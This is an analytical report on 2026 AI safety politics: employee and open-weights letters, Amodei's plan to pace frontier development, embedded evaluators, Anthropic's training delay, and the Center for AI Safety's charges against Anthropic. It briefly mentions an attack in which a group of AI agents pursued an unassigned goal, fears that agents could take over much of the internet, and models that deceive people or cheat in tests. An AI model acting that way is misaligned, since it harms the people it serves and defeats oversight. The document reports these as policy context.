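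Only 76 people had left comments when the site listed 1,171 signatories. The commenters may have held stronger views than the rest, so the comments show that opinions varied but not how common each opinion was.

Dean Ball's signature is the most surprising, because he had attacked the superintelligence statement in October 2025. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, which may have influenced him, but he had not reversed his position. He had objected that the 2025 statement set a goal without a method, and the July signatories were asking for a method. He wrote that he did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI development, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

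Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the request did not threaten any laboratory's competitive position, which may explain why so many senior employees could sign it. The difficult decision would come once the tools existed and somebody wanted to use them.

### The letter about open models

Four days before the employees' letter, companies had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which had a very different emphasis. It concerns models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and modify them. Willison reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI joined later.

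These companies argued that closed models can fail or be hacked without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them concentrates power. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting open models on safety grounds.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States and that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models.

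A company could support both July letters without contradicting itself, because one concerned the publication of finished models and the other the speed of future research. But the two aims could conflict. If several governments agreed to bar companies from training anything above a certain level for six months, and one company had already published a model just below that level, people outside the agreement could build on it to exceed the limit. Neither letter contained a rule, so OpenAI did not have to say what should happen in such a case.

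### Amodei's plan and the replies

Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing because they trusted nobody else to get there first. The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

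A few days later, Amodei went further than the employees' letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. AI had become better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

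He had not signed the pause letter in 2023, and he still thought a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now researchers could use extra time to study models that sometimes deceived people or cheated in tests.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and they would check whether it kept its safety commitments.
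2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, while Musk posted that "Dario is right".

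Competition law could prevent companies from carrying out the second step by themselves. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei suggested that governments host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Without an exemption, the two laboratories in the earlier example might break the law by agreeing to the pause they both prefer. The obstacle is real, but it also gives a company that would rather race a respectable reason not to negotiate.

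On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 13 October about 400 scientists signed a letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient.

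Amodei agreed with the scientists on this point. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that he wanted a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from moving on to its own successor without human intervention. Under his proposal, regulators could also block models that had passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

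### What the companies had done by December

By early December, the companies had carried out some of these promises, though outsiders could verify only part of what they reported.

| Measure | What companies or officials had promised or proposed | Reported progress | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Continuing access like an employee's | Evaluators had started work, with less access than promised, according to Mowshowitz | The evaluators' own findings |
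| Evaluators inside OpenAI | The same commitment | OpenAI had brought in evaluators whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded" | The evaluators' own findings |
| Delay in training Anthropic's next leading model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic reported the delay | A legal filing that mentioned a delay, but not the original schedule |
| Wait before using a new model to improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment at Anthropic | Anthropic had adopted the rule | Little, unless evaluators watched how staff used the model |
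| Limits on speed that bind several companies | Amodei's proposal to companies and governments | Still a proposal | Nothing yet |
| Cooperation with China | A hotline for reporting AI incidents | The White House had taken steps to establish it | The governments' announcements |

Admitting evaluators was the easiest step for one company to take alone, but even that conflicted with commercial interests. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that laboratories were doing something useful by admitting evaluators but were withholding full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see a company's most valuable research may miss the work that matters most to the pace of AI development. But a company could reasonably refuse to show everything to an evaluator who also visits its competitors.

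The training delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It also reported moving more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to these two areas.

Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule and that the company alone would decide when it was ready. It also points out that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a 26 October document for investors, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. Anthropic had meanwhile released new models in September and November.

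The earlier filing supports Anthropic on one point. A company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in such a filing, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. The filing also shows that critics' complaints in November did not cause the delay. It does not show how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, which would depend partly on whether it could have used January's computing power or staff earlier.

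By late November, OpenAI had published how much its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and proposed the figure as a way to measure pace, according to Mowshowitz. This was a possible example of the tools the employees had asked for. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If laboratories shared these figures, they could compare how quickly each was advancing. But a laboratory could misreport its results, and better text prediction does not show how dangerous a model is.

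### The charges against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November. The next day, Anthropic's shares began trading after a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the Center says it "joined" the signatories. It probably did more, since the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center.

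The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its interests.

Mint reports that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its Claude models helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark accused the company's leaders of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors in private. However, the filing was public, so investors and critics could read both messages.

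Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company can set an example. He calls this a "race to the top", because other companies may copy its safety practices to attract employees and customers. He concedes that the example works better when Anthropic leads the industry, and that leading also speeds up the industry. He and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic adds speed, but disagree about whether its influence on other companies makes up for it.

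The charge about safety pledges is largely right. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk unless it had the required protections. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it led the field and judged that going ahead would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

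Like Google with its promise about weapons, Anthropic could withdraw this pledge on its own. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to accept, because the company published the new policy and its co-founder Jared Kaplan defended it in an interview with *Time*. Anthropic also added regular public reports on risk. Nine months later it delayed training without waiting for its rivals, so it was still somewhat willing to slow down, though no longer obliged to.

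The record on lobbying is mixed too. The Center accused Anthropic of resisting California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, but Anthropic had cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047 and openly supported SB 53 in 2025. The Center replies that the company supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

A leaked draft of a federal bill strengthened the Center's case. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and its critics objected that it would override important state laws. Anthony Cimino, who led the company's work with the federal government, replied that federal law should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong standard, and promised to revise the draft. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that states should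 be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This brought Anthropic closer to its critics, but Cimino had promised revisions before the statement appeared, so the statement may have had little to do with the shift.

### Who signed, and who did not

The list published on 18 November had 92 names. Several signatories, including three leaders of PauseAI organisations, came from groups that wanted to stop or pause the development of more powerful AI. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. He told Exame that if he was right about superintelligence there would be "no survivors", whichever company built it. But the list also included Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, two entrepreneurs who wanted AI to advance quickly.

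Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the members of this coalition disagreed about almost everything else. They could agree on the statement because it did not call for slower development. Its charge of "self-serving regulation" could also appeal to people with opposite complaints about Anthropic. Hendrycks's organisation thought Anthropic had tried to weaken safety laws, while an opponent of regulation could take the phrase to mean that Anthropic wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals.

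Some signatories may also have had commercial motives. Igor Babuschkin had co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and ran another AI company. Others worked to promote open technology, which gave them a reason to dislike Anthropic's warnings about open models. But most signatories were academics, writers and campaigners, so rivalry between companies cannot explain many of the signatures.

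The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that he found the text too strong. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed privately but feared for their relationships or funding. That may well be true, since a small non-profit can suffer if it offends a large company or the people who have made money from it. But Hendrycks was explaining why his own statement did not have more support, and the organisations he mentioned have not confirmed it publicly.

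Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were not on the published list either, although all three had signed both the Center's 2023 statement and the superintelligence statement. They may have disagreed with the charges, avoided the dispute or never been invited. Whatever the reason, their absence makes it hard to treat the November list as the 2023 coalition without the companies.

Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, possibly in part because of rules on what companies may say around a share sale. It had been more willing to answer critics a few weeks earlier, in late October, when Amodei replied at length to a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft bill. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei pointed to costly decisions such as delaying the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and refusing to sell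 to companies based in China.

### Agreement on the danger and its limits

Amodei and Hendrycks had both signed the 2023 extinction statement. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at the time. Neither has disowned the 2023 statement. Amodei warned of catastrophe again in September 2026, and the first charge in Hendrycks's new statement relied on Anthropic's warnings.

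Neither of these two had disowned the text, so by that test the 2023 coalition was still intact, at least as far as they are concerned. The text is too vague to test whether signatories act in line with it, and Amodei broke no promise by continuing to build powerful AI. To call him a defector, a critic would have to argue that no reasonable person could treat preventing extinction as a priority and still run Anthropic. Many of the November signatories would probably argue this, but Amodei answers that less careful developers would otherwise lead the field.

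The quarrel also predates the share sale. Amodei had not signed the superintelligence statement, and Anthropic and the Center had wanted different things from SB 1047 in 2024. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the November statement, had already called Anthropic the "most insidious" AI company in *Anthropic delenda est*. She argued that it had convinced people superintelligence could be safe as long as Anthropic built it. The share sale let her and others make this argument to a larger audience.

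The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, describes a split between people who want Anthropic to control AI and people who want to stop AI development. It claims that both camps distrust ordinary people. This account fits some signatories but leaves out Verdon and Hotz, who signed although they favoured faster progress. It also treats support for Anthropic as a wish for Anthropic to rule, which Amodei rejects.

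A week after the statement, Amodei rejected a similar claim, an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic were comfortable with giving superintelligent AI some of humanity's decision-making power. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論*, a Japanese summary, he replied that Axios had confused automating tasks with handing over government, and that people should control AI through legitimate democratic processes. Executives at other companies had already begun to distance themselves from the idea, so competitors as well as campaigners were now criticizing Anthropic.

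The dispute is mostly about means, but Amodei and Soares also disagree about how large the danger is. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". If he thinks a pause is undesirable only because China or another rival would continue, he and many of his critics want the same thing and disagree about whether they can get it. But he also believes that developers can build advanced AI safely and that a pause would delay its benefits, while Soares believes that advanced AI would kill everyone.

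Mowshowitz suggested separating the two by asking Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, the remaining argument would be about verification, China and competition law, on which he had already made proposals. If he said no, his critics would know that even a perfect agreement with Beijing would not persuade him to support an indefinite pause.

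The November signatories have little reason to stay together. They made no demand of investors that they could keep pressing after the shares began trading, and they have not agreed on any law. PauseAI's leaders and Verdon could condemn the same company just before its share sale, but they would want opposite things from almost any bill to regulate it.
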